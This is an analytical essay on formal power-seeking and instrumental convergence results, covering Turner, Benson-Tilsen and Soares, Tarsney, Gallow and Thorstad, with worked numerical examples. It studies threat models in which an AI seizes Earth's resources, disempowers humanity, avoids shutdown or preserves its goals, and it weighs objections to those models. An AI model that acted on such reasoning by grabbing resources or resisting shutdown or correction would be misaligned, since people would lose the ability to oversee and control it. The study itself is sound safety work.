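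Sometimes an agent can wait at the fork until it learns its goal and then pick the better route. For a detour of 30 steps in the same example, knowing the goal before choosing is worth 0.765, compared with 0.672 for committing to the detour and 0.667 for committing to the direct route. If it will learn its goal within 12 steps, the agent, like the firm with the factory, does better to wait than to commit to either route.

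Turner and colleagues also tested the value of keeping options open in two small grid worlds. In each, one agent followed the best policy for reaching a green square. Another had the same goal but was penalized whenever an action changed its ability to pursue 20 randomly generated goals. After ten steps, the researchers replaced the objective with each of 1,000 random ones and scored how well each agent had done and could still do.

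In the Options world, where an agent can irreversibly push a crate into a corner, the cautious agent scored higher on 78 per cent of the objectives, with a median advantage of 10.27. In the Damage world, where an agent can bump into a person pacing back and forth, the cautious agent scored higher on only 49 per cent of objectives, with a median advantage of −0.03. Its average advantage was still 1.22 because it did much better on a few objectives.

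In Damage, as with a detour of 24 to 30 steps in the table, preserving options was therefore worthwhile on average but did not help with most goals. The researchers were unsure why these results differed from those in Options. The experiment did not vary the length of a detour, and neither agent was solving the delayed-goal problem directly, but it shows that this pattern can occur outside the formulas.

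### What the numbers depend on

The break-even delays above are sensitive to how much the outcomes differ in value. If all values lie between 0.9 and 1, choosing between two outcomes is almost as good as choosing among ten, so an agent with a few options nearby has little reason to go further for more. At γ = 0.99, an agent unsure of its goal should then accept only 2 extra steps instead of 30, and for most known goals, the detour is worthwhile only if it takes a single step.

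Heavy-tailed values, where a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest, have the opposite effect. Suppose values follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, so that every outcome is worth at least 1, a quarter are worth more than 2 and one in a hundred is worth more than 10. On average, the best of ten outcomes is then worth more than twice as much as the best of two. The unsure agent should accept up to 75 extra steps, while the detour is better for most known goals if it adds no more than 59. The gap between the two limits grows from 7 steps to 16, because rare, very valuable outcomes raise the average more than they raise the share of goals that benefit.

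With heavy tails, there is also no upper limit on how long a worthwhile detour can be, because the average value of the best outcome grows without limit as options are added. At γ = 0.99, an agent that can collect one more option per step should stop at 49 options, compared with nine under the uniform distribution. Much of the disagreement about whether capable agents will gather options may therefore depend on whether their goals have a few outcomes that are far better than the rest. The uniform distribution simplifies the calculation but does not show which case is more common.

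The break-even delay also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent collects nothing on the way. Suppose instead that each step of the detour yields 1/2 on average, the same as an outcome picked at random. With uniform values between 0 and 1, the unsure agent then gives up, on each step, only the difference between 1/2 and the 2/3 it could be getting. At γ = 0.99, its break-even delay rises from 30 steps to 89. An agent that can do useful work while it gathers resources should be willing to spend much longer gathering them.

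The model also makes the choice of outcome final. If an agent can move around freely and change its mind, being in a position with more options is worth less. One example is a maze in which each cell has a random reward and the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. An agent that cares only about its next step has a POWER of 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 at a junction of three corridors, because it can choose from two, three and four cells respectively. For a more patient agent, the distance to the rest of the maze matters too, so a junction near the centre is better than one at the edge.

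But patience also makes the differences in POWER between neighbouring states smaller. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, such a move can raise POWER by at most 0.01, about as much as the agent can lose from a one-step delay.

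According to Tannira and Bettencourt, γ can stand for impatience, the risk that the agent or the reward will be gone by the time the reward is due, or changes in the standard by which the agent measures its reward. In reinforcement learning, they write, designers mostly choose the discount factor for computational convenience, so a trained agent's willingness to take detours may partly reflect a technical setting. They add that slower growth in a reward has the same effect on behaviour as faster discounting, so an agent that ignores a nearby resource may be impatient, or it may be very patient but expect little from having the resource.

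In all these calculations, a new option is valuable only if the agent ends up choosing it. A resource that increases what the agent produces at every later step can be worth a longer delay, even if it gives the agent no new outcomes to choose from.

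## Resources that multiply output, and goals too small to need them

A second oven doubles the number of loaves a baker can make in an hour, though it adds no new recipes. Whether fetching one is worth the morning depends on how much bread the baker still has to make. Likewise, whether an agent should stop to get a faster computer or the money to hire help depends on how much work it has left.

### How long a job has to be

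Suppose an agent completes one unit of work per step and has W units to do. If it starts at once, it needs W steps. It could instead spend k steps getting a resource, doing no work in the meantime, and then complete g units per step. The detour takes k + W/g steps in total, which is less than W when

W > kg/(g − 1).

The detour saves time only if the remaining work, measured in steps at the old rate, exceeds kg/(g − 1). If getting the resource takes 10 steps (k = 10) and doubles the agent's speed (g = 2), the threshold is 20 steps. The detour would lengthen a 15-step job to 17.5 steps, so the agent should skip it, but it would shorten a 25-step job to 22.5.

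A resource that speeds up the work by a tenth is worth a ten-step detour for jobs longer than 110 steps. One that makes the agent ten times faster is worth it for jobs longer than about 11. But no resource is worth a ten-step detour for a job of ten steps or fewer, because the agent could finish the job in the time it takes to get the resource.

If the agent receives a single reward for finishing, its patience doesn't change this rule. Finishing sooner is then better at every discount rate γ below 1, and a high γ only reduces what the agent loses by taking the slower route. The same rule applies to an agent that has a fixed time and wants to produce as much as it can. With 15 steps, it produces 15 units directly and 10 by the detour, and with 25 steps it produces 25 directly and 30 by the detour.

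Patience does matter to an agent that earns a reward for each unit of output and never runs out of work. It should accept the delay if γᵏg is greater than 1. At γ = 0.99, doubling its output is worth a detour of up to 68 steps. In the last section, choosing among ten outcomes instead of two was worth a detour of up to 30 steps.

The threshold falls if the agent can do some work during the detour. If it works at half speed for those ten steps, it breaks even on a job of 15 units instead of 20. A resource that wears out is worth less. If it doubles the agent's speed for ten steps and then breaks, it can at best make up for the time lost on the detour, however long the job is.

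### Growing first and choosing a destination later

An agent may be able to double its speed more than once. The same rule applies to each doubling, with the remaining work measured in steps at the agent's current speed. If every doubling takes 10 steps, the agent should keep doubling until it has 20 or fewer steps of work left.

| Size of job | Doublings in the quickest plan | Steps spent doubling | Steps spent on the job | Total steps |
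|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 | 3 | 30 | 12.5 | 42.5 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 60 | 15.6 | 75.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | 160 | 15.3 | 175.3 |

For the larger jobs, the agent spends most of its time getting faster and always does the work in the last 10 to 20 steps. Suppose one agent has to make a million paperclips, another has to copy a million pages, and the same resources speed up both kinds of work. An observer could not tell the two agents apart for the first 160 steps. If they had only 15 paperclips to make and 15 pages to copy, they would never take the same action.

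The economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow studied a more general version of this pattern in *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958). Their planner wants an economy to end up with the largest possible stocks of goods in some chosen proportions. The economy can grow fastest when it holds its goods in one particular mix, which may be quite different from the mix the planner wants at the end. They compared this fastest-growing mix to a turnpike, a toll road. A driver going to the next village should use the minor roads, but one crossing the country should go out of the way to join the turnpike and leave it near the destination.

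According to the turnpike theorem, if the plan is long enough, the economy stays close to the fastest-growing mix for all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the time. This is true whatever stocks the economy starts with and whatever the planner wants at the end, so planners with very different aims follow much the same path for most of the way. Over a short period, the best path may never come near that mix.

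The usual proof adds up what an economy loses by staying off the turnpike. At suitable prices, each period spent well away from the fastest-growing mix reduces the growth in the value of the economy's stocks by at least a fixed proportion. These losses compound, so a plan that stays off the turnpike for too many periods ends up behind one that joined it early. *Turnpike Theory* (McKenzie, 1976) uses this "value loss" method to derive turnpike theorems for economies whose conditions change over time, though without uncertainty.

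Turner and colleagues cite McKenzie's paper as an earlier study of how behaviour converges, alongside the biology of convergent evolution, in which features such as flight evolve independently. The turnpike theorem is arguably more useful for judging detours than their own theorems, which count the goals that favour an action or a set of outcomes, because it accounts for the length of the journey and allows for goals too close to justify one.

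The version nearest to the growth rule is about reaching a fixed target in the shortest time. An earlier proof showed that the number of periods a quickest path spends away from the turnpike doesn't increase with the distance to the target, provided the target does not become too lopsided. Panek (2021), in *The minimal-time growth problem and 'very strong' turnpike theorem*, adds that if the path reaches the turnpike with more than one period to go, it stays there in every later period except possibly the last. This stronger result assumes only one quickest path and a target close to the turnpike's proportions. In an economy that can grow by 10 per cent per period, the target can be out of proportion by no more than 10 per cent.

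Both of Panek's results also assume that an economy can always double its outputs by doubling its inputs. An agent that has to buy or take its resources from others is unlikely to grow so easily. If each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, the quickest plan for the 1,000-unit job includes three doublings instead of six. The plan for the million-unit job includes eight instead of 16, which makes the agent 256 times faster instead of 65,536 times. The case for gathering resources first therefore depends on both the size of the goal and how quickly growth becomes difficult.

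### Taking resources from places the agent does not care about

To increase its resources, an agent often draws on parts of the world that have nothing to do with its goal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model when an agent will do this and argue that, under very general assumptions, rational agents will "tend to seize all available resources".

Their universe consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state. Picture a workshop and a meadow. The agent starts with a set of resources, and the following happens at every step:

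1. The agent divides its resources among the regions, and can keep some in reserve.
2. In each region, it picks one of the actions that the resources there make possible. It can always do nothing, which takes no resources.
3. Each region moves to its next state. The agent collects whatever resources its actions left over or produced, and can use them in any region at the next step.

In the model, a resource can be energy, matter or a technology. A technology is something the agent must have before it can turn one resource into another. The agent may also be unable to reach a distant region until it has used the resources needed to travel there. When the agent stops, it scores each region based only on the region's final state and adds up the scores. It follows the plan that leads to the highest total.

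An agent is *indifferent* to a region if its score for that region is always the same. An agent that cares only about the number of chairs in the workshop is indifferent to the meadow, so it acts in the meadow only to get resources for the workshop. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action in a region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields more.

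If the agent is indifferent to the meadow and can get a cheap lunch there with resources that its best plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan takes the lunch. This first theorem is weak, because another optimal plan may leave the meadow alone. The second theorem adds the condition that the meadow's resources let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them. In that case, every optimal plan draws resources from the meadow.

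A third theorem covers regions that the agent cares about somewhat. Suppose the agent can score 10 in the workshop without the meadow's resources and 14 with them. If the state of the meadow can change the total score by at most 3, every optimal plan still takes resources from the meadow. If it can change the total by 5, the theorem does not apply, and the agent may score higher by leaving the meadow as it is.

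Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a "Bit Universe", in which each region contains the same number of bits. A bit is 0, 1 or permanently disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which disorders it and yields a unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives more weight to some regions than to others. If a region has no weight, every optimal plan burns all of its bits or all but one. If a region has some weight, every optimal plan leaves at most one 0 there, because the agent burns the other 0s or turns them into 1s.

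The result for the region with no weight requires the other regions to start with at least as many 0s as that region has bits. In other words, the agent's goal must be large enough to need all of those bits. Suppose the region has 100 bits and the rest of the universe has only ten 0s. The agent then needs only ten units of energy, so a plan that burns ten of the region's bits and leaves the other 90 untouched is as good as any.

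### When the region is not worth stripping

The model leaves out most of the disadvantages of a detour. Only the final state counts and the agent has unlimited time, so it loses nothing by finishing late. It would be indifferent between doing the 15-unit job in 15 steps and in 17.5. It also acts in every region at once, so gathering energy in the meadow takes no time away from the workshop.

The formal definition of a cheap lunch also excludes investments that are slow to return what was put into them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make and return it later. But their definition requires each action to preserve the resources put into it, so the panels qualify only if a single step is long enough for them to return that energy. The theorems show that an agent will take nearly free resources if it has a use for them, as the paper's heading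 for this part, "Inexpensive Resources are Consumed", suggests.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a superintelligent machine with no interest in people would leave them alone only if the resources it could get from the human-occupied region were not worth the effort of acquiring them. They find this implausible for the Earth, where each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average another 100 million joules in plants and other biomass.

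They add that richer resources elsewhere, such as sunlight in the asteroid belt, aren't enough reason for the agent to leave the Earth's alone, since it could take both. That follows in a model where the agent acts everywhere at the same time. But if it has a limited number of machines, using them on Earth means not using them in the asteroid belt. The richer source is then a reason to leave the poorer one alone, at least until the agent has machines to spare.

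How hard it is to take something also depends on who defends it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent will trade with people if trade is the easiest way to get what those people have. But they consider it reasonable to assume that trade is easiest only if the agent is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad does not dispute the proofs, but he objects to using them as evidence that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that nobody doubted that a machine indifferent to people would treat them badly. But the argument about power-seeking is supposed to cover agents with many different goals, including those that care about people.

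The third theorem covers such agents, but Thorstad thinks it shifts the question from which goals agents will pursue to how they will trade one region's interests against another's. Almost everyone who manages resources sometimes moves them from one place to another, and should. It would be alarming if superintelligent agents were likely to make trades large enough to disempower humanity, but the theorem does not show that they are. It describes what happens if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most the agent could lose in the region, but not how often that will be the case.

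Thorstad notes that philosophers have long worried about trades that sacrifice some people for a larger total, and have proposed many ways to block them. An agent could accept moral limits on what it may do to increase the total, give priority to those who are worst off, or avoid risk. It could also have a bounded utility function, which limits how good any outcome can be and so makes it "less attractive to rob Peter to pay Paul". A superintelligent agent should be able to reason in these ways, and if the model assumes that it can't, it describes an agent that is capable enough to overpower humanity but can't consider the reasons against doing so.

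He also asks where the weights in the Bit Universe come from. Designers presumably choose them and could give the human region a large weight, in which case the agent would move resources into that region. Another simple safeguard would be for the agent to estimate the probability that people would judge an act non-catastrophic, then either multiply the act's value by that probability or ignore acts whose probability falls below some threshold.

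The original paper partly answers the point about weights. An agent that gives a region a large weight still rearranges it. In the Bit Universe, it fills the region with 1s, whether or not the residents want them. A large weight therefore protects people only if the agent values the same things about their region as they do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad responds that this claim goes well beyond what they prove.

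He is right that the theorems do not support it. But his safeguard does not avoid the difficulty, because it depends on the agent correctly estimating what people would judge catastrophic, even for plans unlike any people have considered. Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves propose choosing better goals or building agents that do not maximise, and they concede that their model may have "little bearing" on what particular algorithms with limited computing power will find. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how hard it is to give an agent suitable goals, which their model does not address.

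Thorstad's restatement has the agent add up its score at every step, while the original by Benson-Tilsen and Soares counts only the final state. With a fixed end date, their proofs would work for his version too. But under his scoring, resources that arrive late would have less time to raise the total, so fewer of them would be worth a detour.

### Whether a bounded goal is enough

A bounded utility function is one way to give an agent a *bounded goal*, a goal it can fully achieve with limited resources, such as filling one cauldron with water. By the growth rule, an agent with a small job has no reason to spend a long time getting faster. The second theorem does not apply if the agent can already reach the highest possible score, because extra resources cannot make a better outcome possible.

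However, a bounded goal can still be very large. The million-unit job in the table is bounded, and the quickest plan for it begins with 16 doublings. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses an AI that would be satisfied with the resources of a few solar systems. That AI would still start on Earth, and the most straightforward way to get the rest would be to extract the Earth's resources, which would make the planet uninhabitable.

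Uncertainty creates a different problem, even for small goals. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In the example, the broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. Even when the cauldron is full, the broom can't be certain of it, because there might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If the broom is 99.9 per cent sure and maximises its expected score, it keeps fetching water because being 99.99 per cent sure would be better.

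Bostrom makes the same point with an agent whose only goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips (ten in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter of his book). Once the agent seems to have made ten, it always prefers becoming more certain of the count to stopping. This problem does not arise in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model because the agent knows exactly what each plan leads to. When outcomes are uncertain, almost any extra resource allows a slightly better expected score, so the condition of their second theorem is again easy to meet.

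But the gain from extra certainty shrinks, while the effort needed to get it may not. When the chance of success is 99.9 per cent, removing all remaining doubt is worth at most a thousandth of the goal. Suppose each round of checking halves that doubt. The first round adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success, the second 0.025, the third 0.0125 and the fourth 0.00625. If the effort of a round is as bad for the broom as losing 0.01 percentage points, it should stop after three. If each round takes a tenth of that effort, it should stop after six. It keeps checking for ever only if checking takes no effort, or if the effort falls as fast as the gain.

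Soares's argument is about a system that has "extra resources lying around", and for such a system, checking may have no downside. Acquiring more resources is different from using idle ones. If the broom seized the town's reservoir in case of a leak, people would come to stop it. If their intervention raised the chance of an empty cauldron by more than one in a thousand, the broom would do better to leave the reservoir alone, however much water it could get.

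This answer is weaker for a very powerful agent, which might be able to take the reservoir with almost no risk. A bounded goal limits what the agent can gain from more resources, but it doesn't keep them hard or risky to get. If an agent cares only about the cauldron, even a tiny gain is reason enough to acquire them when the downside is smaller still. An agent with other goals has less reason to keep checking endlessly, because it has other uses for its time.

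Designers can add a penalty or remove the gain, for example by setting a deadline. If the cauldron has to be full at noon, nothing the broom does in the afternoon can change whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to keep checking. Telling it to fill the cauldron as soon as possible doesn't have this effect. The broom then has a reason to go straight to the well, but because a late success is still better than none, it also has a reason to keep checking after it has filled the cauldron.

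A goal that repeats, such as filling the cauldron every morning, also discourages excessive checking, because anything that endangers tomorrow's work now counts against the goal. But repetition also makes the job larger, which can make resources worth acquiring. A pump may not be worth building to fill one cauldron, but it probably is if the agent must fill one every morning for ten years, which is more than 3,600 cauldrons.

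In the slides *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, Soares defines a "task" as a goal bounded in space, time, how fully the agent can achieve it, and the effort needed. The broom's goal most obviously lacks the limit on effort. A looser approach is to let the agent accept any plan that is good enough. It could then stop at 99.9 per cent, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that building a powerful helper to do the job would also count as good enough.

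Soares applies the same requirement to a system's internal processes. A system whose overall goal is to fill one cauldron may contain a process that optimizes memory use with no stopping point. That process could benefit from more resources long after the cauldron is full.

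## Detours that may fail or close off other choices

In most of the examples so far, an agent that seeks a resource gets it and can still reach the outcomes it could have reached without the detour. Real detours are less dependable. The robot may break down on its way to the desk, or someone may lock the reading room while it is there. Tarsney's definition of power covers both cases because it is based on the probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes.

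### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney represents a situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, and it can randomize. Following a strategy gives each outcome some probability, and the list of these probabilities is a *lottery*. An agent's power in a position depends on which lotteries are available to it there.

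Suppose a robot can end up in the reading room, the workshop or the laboratory. If its wheels work, it can enter any room with certainty, and by choosing at random it can also produce every other lottery over the three. If the wheels are so worn that it drifts into each room with probability one-third whatever it does, it can produce only that one lottery.

The agent's goal is a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. The agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. An observer who knows nothing about the goal can treat the utility function as random. Tarsney sets three conditions on this randomness. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not make the function more or less likely, no region of possible functions can have zero probability, and the agent must almost certainly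 prefer some outcomes to others. The utilities need not be independent or uniformly distributed, so his results cover many more cases than the formulas for break-even delay.

He then considers an agent that must choose between a stronger and a weaker position, and picks at random if indifferent. A definition of "stronger" is *weakly convergent* if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the stronger position as the weaker one. It is *strictly convergent* if the agent is always more likely to choose the stronger position, and *absolutely convergent* if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

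### Four definitions of a stronger position

Under the simplest definition, inclusion, one position is stronger than another if it offers every lottery that the other offers and at least one more. For example, suppose someone offers the robot a free keycard in the lobby. The robot can enter only the reading room without the card, but all three rooms with it. Assuming it likes no two rooms equally, the robot strictly prefers to have the card with probability 2/3. Otherwise the reading room is its favourite and it tosses a coin, so it takes the card with probability 5/6 overall. Tarsney states in Proposition 1 that inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

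Interiority is more demanding. The stronger position must offer every lottery available in the weaker one, and every slight adjustment of those lotteries. Suppose new wheels let the drifting robot raise its chance of reaching any one room to a half, with a quarter for each of the others. The robot gains from the wheels whichever room it likes best. In general, an agent in the stronger position can take the best lottery from the weaker one and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Interiority is therefore absolutely convergent (Proposition 2).

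Tarsney argues that these two definitions cover several of the usual candidates for instrumental goals. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If it could have produced the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as many options. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power may resemble the new wheels, though he admits that this comparison takes "quite a bit of idealization".

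Neither definition can compare positions that lead to different outcomes. Tarsney's other two definitions let an observer swap outcomes before comparing positions, much as Turner and colleagues do with states. Under permuted inclusion, a position is stronger if it offers a relabelled copy of every lottery in the weaker position and at least one more. Tarsney states in Proposition 3 that permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent. In his counterexample, an agent can go up or down. Going up gives it outcome A with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. Going down lets it choose between a lottery that gives A 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6 and one that gives A 1/6, B 2/3 and C 1/6.

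Swapping A and B turns the lottery available by going up into one of the two available by going down, so going down gives the agent more power. But agents that prefer A go up and agents that prefer B go down, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery helps only agents that would have gone down anyway.

Permuted interiority rules out such cases by requiring room for adjustment around the relabelled copy. Because of that room, some agents that would otherwise have narrowly preferred the weaker position prefer the stronger one, so the definition is strictly convergent (Proposition 4). It is not absolutely convergent, because an agent may still strongly prefer an outcome that is more likely in the weaker position.

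| Definition | What the stronger position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery of the weaker position and at least one more | More likely to choose it |
| Interiority | Every lottery of the weaker position, with room to adjust each in any direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after swapping outcomes | At least as likely to choose it |
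| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after swapping outcomes | More likely to choose it |

### How much risk a better position is worth

In all these comparisons, the agent can have the stronger position just by choosing it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks this makes it too easy to show that power is useful. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) argues that if an agent can get power without giving anything up, that power is instrumentally valuable only in the sense that birthday candles or the ability to dance the Macarena would be on the same terms. Being useful in this sense does not show that superintelligent robots will seek candles, dancing or power.

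He gives becoming a billionaire as his own example of something useful but not worth pursuing. The money might help him achieve his ends, but he values the time he would spend pursuing it more highly, and he might fail.

Tarsney replies that his results also bear on what an agent will give up. Suppose it can stay in a weaker position or attempt to reach a stronger one, with a chance p that the attempt fails and leads to a bad outcome. Let w be the expected utility of the weaker position, s that of the stronger position and f that of failure. The attempt is worthwhile if (1 − p)s + pf is greater than w, or equivalently if

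p < (s − w)/(s − f).

With s = 0.9, w = 0.8 and f = 0, the agent should accept a risk of failure below one in nine. If the stronger position satisfies interiority, s is greater than w for any agent with preferences, so every such agent will accept some risk. Under inclusion, some agents will accept none. For example, a robot whose favourite is the reading room gains nothing from the keycard, so it should not take any risk to get it.

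The acceptable risk of failure depends heavily on what happens after a failure. If a failed attempt leads to an outcome worth 0.5 instead of 0, the agent should accept a risk of up to one in four. If failure only returns the agent to the weaker position, any chance of success is enough. An agent that asks for access and is refused may lose almost nothing, while one that tries to steal it and fails may lose everything it had.

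Delay also lowers the risk of failure that the agent can accept. If the stronger position takes five steps to reach and γ = 0.99, the acceptable risk in the original example falls from 11 per cent to 6.5 per cent. If it takes ten steps, the acceptable risk is 1.7 per cent, and if it takes 12, the detour is not worthwhile even if it is sure to succeed.

Risk also reduces the share of goals for which an attempt is best. Suppose that trying for the keycard causes no delay, that the attempt fails with probability p and is then worth 0, and that the rooms have independent uniform values. Trying is then best for 2(1 − p)/3 of goals. This is the earlier formula for walking to the desk, with 1 − p in place of γ, so a 10 per cent risk of losing everything has the same effect as one step of delay at γ = 0.9. In both cases, the detour is best for 60 per cent of goals. When the risk exceeds 25 per cent,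 going straight to the reading room is best for most goals.

An agent with less to lose should accept more risk. If the weaker position is worth 0.3 instead of 0.8, the threshold rises from one in nine to two in three. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar argument in a reply to critics. They accept that some traditional arguments for instrumental convergence may fail if nothing is known about an AI system's goals, but suggest that assuming more about the system's environment can strengthen those arguments. Their example is an environment where people constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take what the systems produce and frustrate most of the systems' goals. By the same reasoning, an agent that can already get most of what it wants has little reason to take a risky detour.

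Some people have suggested to Gallow that acquiring resources would have such small drawbacks for a superintelligence that it would always be willing to do it. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming the drawbacks are small means assuming something about its desires. That is a good answer when the drawback is harm to people or a broken promise, but it works less well when the drawback is using up time and materials. An agent that needs one step to get a resource instead of ten has nine more steps left for its goal, which is an advantage for most goals.

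### Why no ranking by power covers every choice

Many pairs of positions are not ranked by any of Tarsney's four definitions. A broader definition could rank all positions, but Proposition 5 shows that such a ranking cannot both be even weakly convergent and predict that agents are more likely to choose whichever position it ranks strictly higher. This limit applies, for example, to a definition that scores each position by finding the highest probability the agent can give to each possible set of outcomes and averaging the results.

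The proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the "veto" position, the agent can rule out one outcome, which gives each of the other nine a 1/9 chance. In the "boost" position, it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/4, which leaves 1/12 for each of the others.

Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds most outcomes close to the best possible, and "hard to please" if it finds most close to the worst. Suppose an easy-to-please agent gives nine outcomes a utility of 1 and the tenth 0. The veto is worth 1 to it, because it can rule out the only bad outcome, and the boost is worth 11/12. If a hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other nine 0, the veto is worth 1/9 and the boost 1/4. A population of random agents can consist almost entirely of either kind and still meet Tarsney's three conditions, so someone who knows only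 that those conditions hold cannot tell which position an agent is more likely to choose.

Knowing more about an agent's goals can help predict whether it will choose the boost or the veto. With these numbers, an agent should choose the veto if the average utility of the eight outcomes between its worst and its best is more than five-eighths of the way from the worst to the best. If utilities are independent and uniform, this is true of only 11 per cent of agents, so the boost is a safe prediction. Similarly, POWER can rank any two states because it is calculated from a particular distribution of goals. Proposition 5 rules out a ranking that works without such a distribution.

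Thorstad has a different worry about relabelling in the theorems of Turner and colleagues. He replaces the single shutdown state in their model with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent also cannot leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and entering it becomes optimal for most reward functions.

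If that prediction is right, designers can make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But it may be wrong because a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike. In that case, counting states is not a good way to predict whether the agent would avoid shutdown. The same doubt applies to counting the outcomes a detour makes available. For example, a master key to a hundred identical storerooms may be worth no more to the agent than a key to one of them.

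### What random desires favour

Gallow also starts from an agent with unknown goals, but he makes stronger assumptions about them. The agent's desires give a number to each *world*, a complete way things could turn out. The number has the same expected value for every world, and it is as likely to be a given amount above that value as the same amount below it. Knowing how much the agent likes one world gives no information about how much it likes any other.

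It follows that when an agent with random desires faces a single choice between two acts, its desires are equally likely to favour either, whatever the acts are. For any desires that favour one act, swapping the high and low values gives equally likely desires that favour the other. Gallow does find three tendencies when he looks at larger sets of acts and at sequences of choices.

One bias favours acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the agent has three acts that lead to different worlds, with all the worlds' values drawn from the same normal distribution. One act leads to a single world for certain, and each of the others leads to one of four worlds with equal probability. Averaging over four worlds brings an act's expected value closer to the mean, so the certain act is more often the best or the worst of the three. It is best about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent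 for each of the others, and worst equally often. If anything, this bias counts against detours, since an attempt that might fail usually leaves more to chance than going straight to the goal. Gallow adds that the bias may also count against self-improvement, because an agent cannot easily predict what it will choose after improving its own thinking.

He also finds a bias towards acts that lead to more choices later. In his example, a game offers a different prize each day, and the agent can either take it and end the game or wait for the next one. With ten equally promising prizes, the first is the best for only 10 per cent of possible desires, so the agent waits on the first day for the other 90 per cent.

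Waiting has no downside in this game. Suppose instead that the prizes have independent uniform values between 0 and 1, and that each day of waiting brings a 10 per cent risk that the game ends with nothing. For 64 per cent of possible desires, an agent that knows all the values should wait on the first day. If the daily risk is 25 per cent, the share falls to 46 per cent. Most agents should then take the first prize, so a moderate risk is enough to reverse the bias that Gallow identifies.

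The remaining bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent will choose between A and B, and can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose A. Keeping its desires lets it pick the better of two worlds, while changing them commits it to one. If the worlds are equally promising, keeping its desires is better two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's calculation assumes only that the agent judges the change by its present desires, so it does not rely on such a requirement.

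Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, new technology or more resources. He argues that a bias towards later choices is not a bias towards staying alive, because an act can make further choices possible without making them likely. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so an agent that settles on a plan in advance is much more likely to play.

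That conclusion depends on treating "safe after one round" and "safe after five rounds" as different worlds, which the agent may value differently. Few goals that anyone would give an AI system depend on the number of rounds played. If the agent cared only about whether it ended up alive or dead, random desires would favour the safe option half the time and roulette the other half. The example still shows that an agent can have more choices ahead of it and be much less likely to reach them.

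### An action that works like a resource

A more serious objection is that none of these examples includes an action like acquiring a resource. The agent takes prizes, changes its desires or risks its life, but never does anything that makes its later actions more effective. The result about pairs of acts does not answer this objection. When the acts are complete plans, it implies that any particular plan that starts with getting a tool is as likely to be preferred as any particular plan that does not, but not that the best plan is equally likely to start either way.

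In a simple example, an agent has ten steps to set a dial that starts at zero, and it cares only about the final setting. At each step it can turn the dial one notch in either direction or leave it alone. It can also spend the first step attaching a lever, after which each turn moves the dial ten notches. The lever increases the effects of the agent's later choices but doesn't give it more choices at those steps.

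Without the lever, the agent can reach the 21 settings from −10 to 10. Attaching it leaves nine steps, in which the agent can reach 19 settings, the multiples of ten from −90 to 90. If each setting has an independent value from the same distribution, attaching the lever is better for 43 per cent of goals and worse for 49 per cent. It makes no difference for the rest, because their best setting is −10, 0 or 10, which the agent can reach either way. On these assumptions, there is no bias towards getting the lever.

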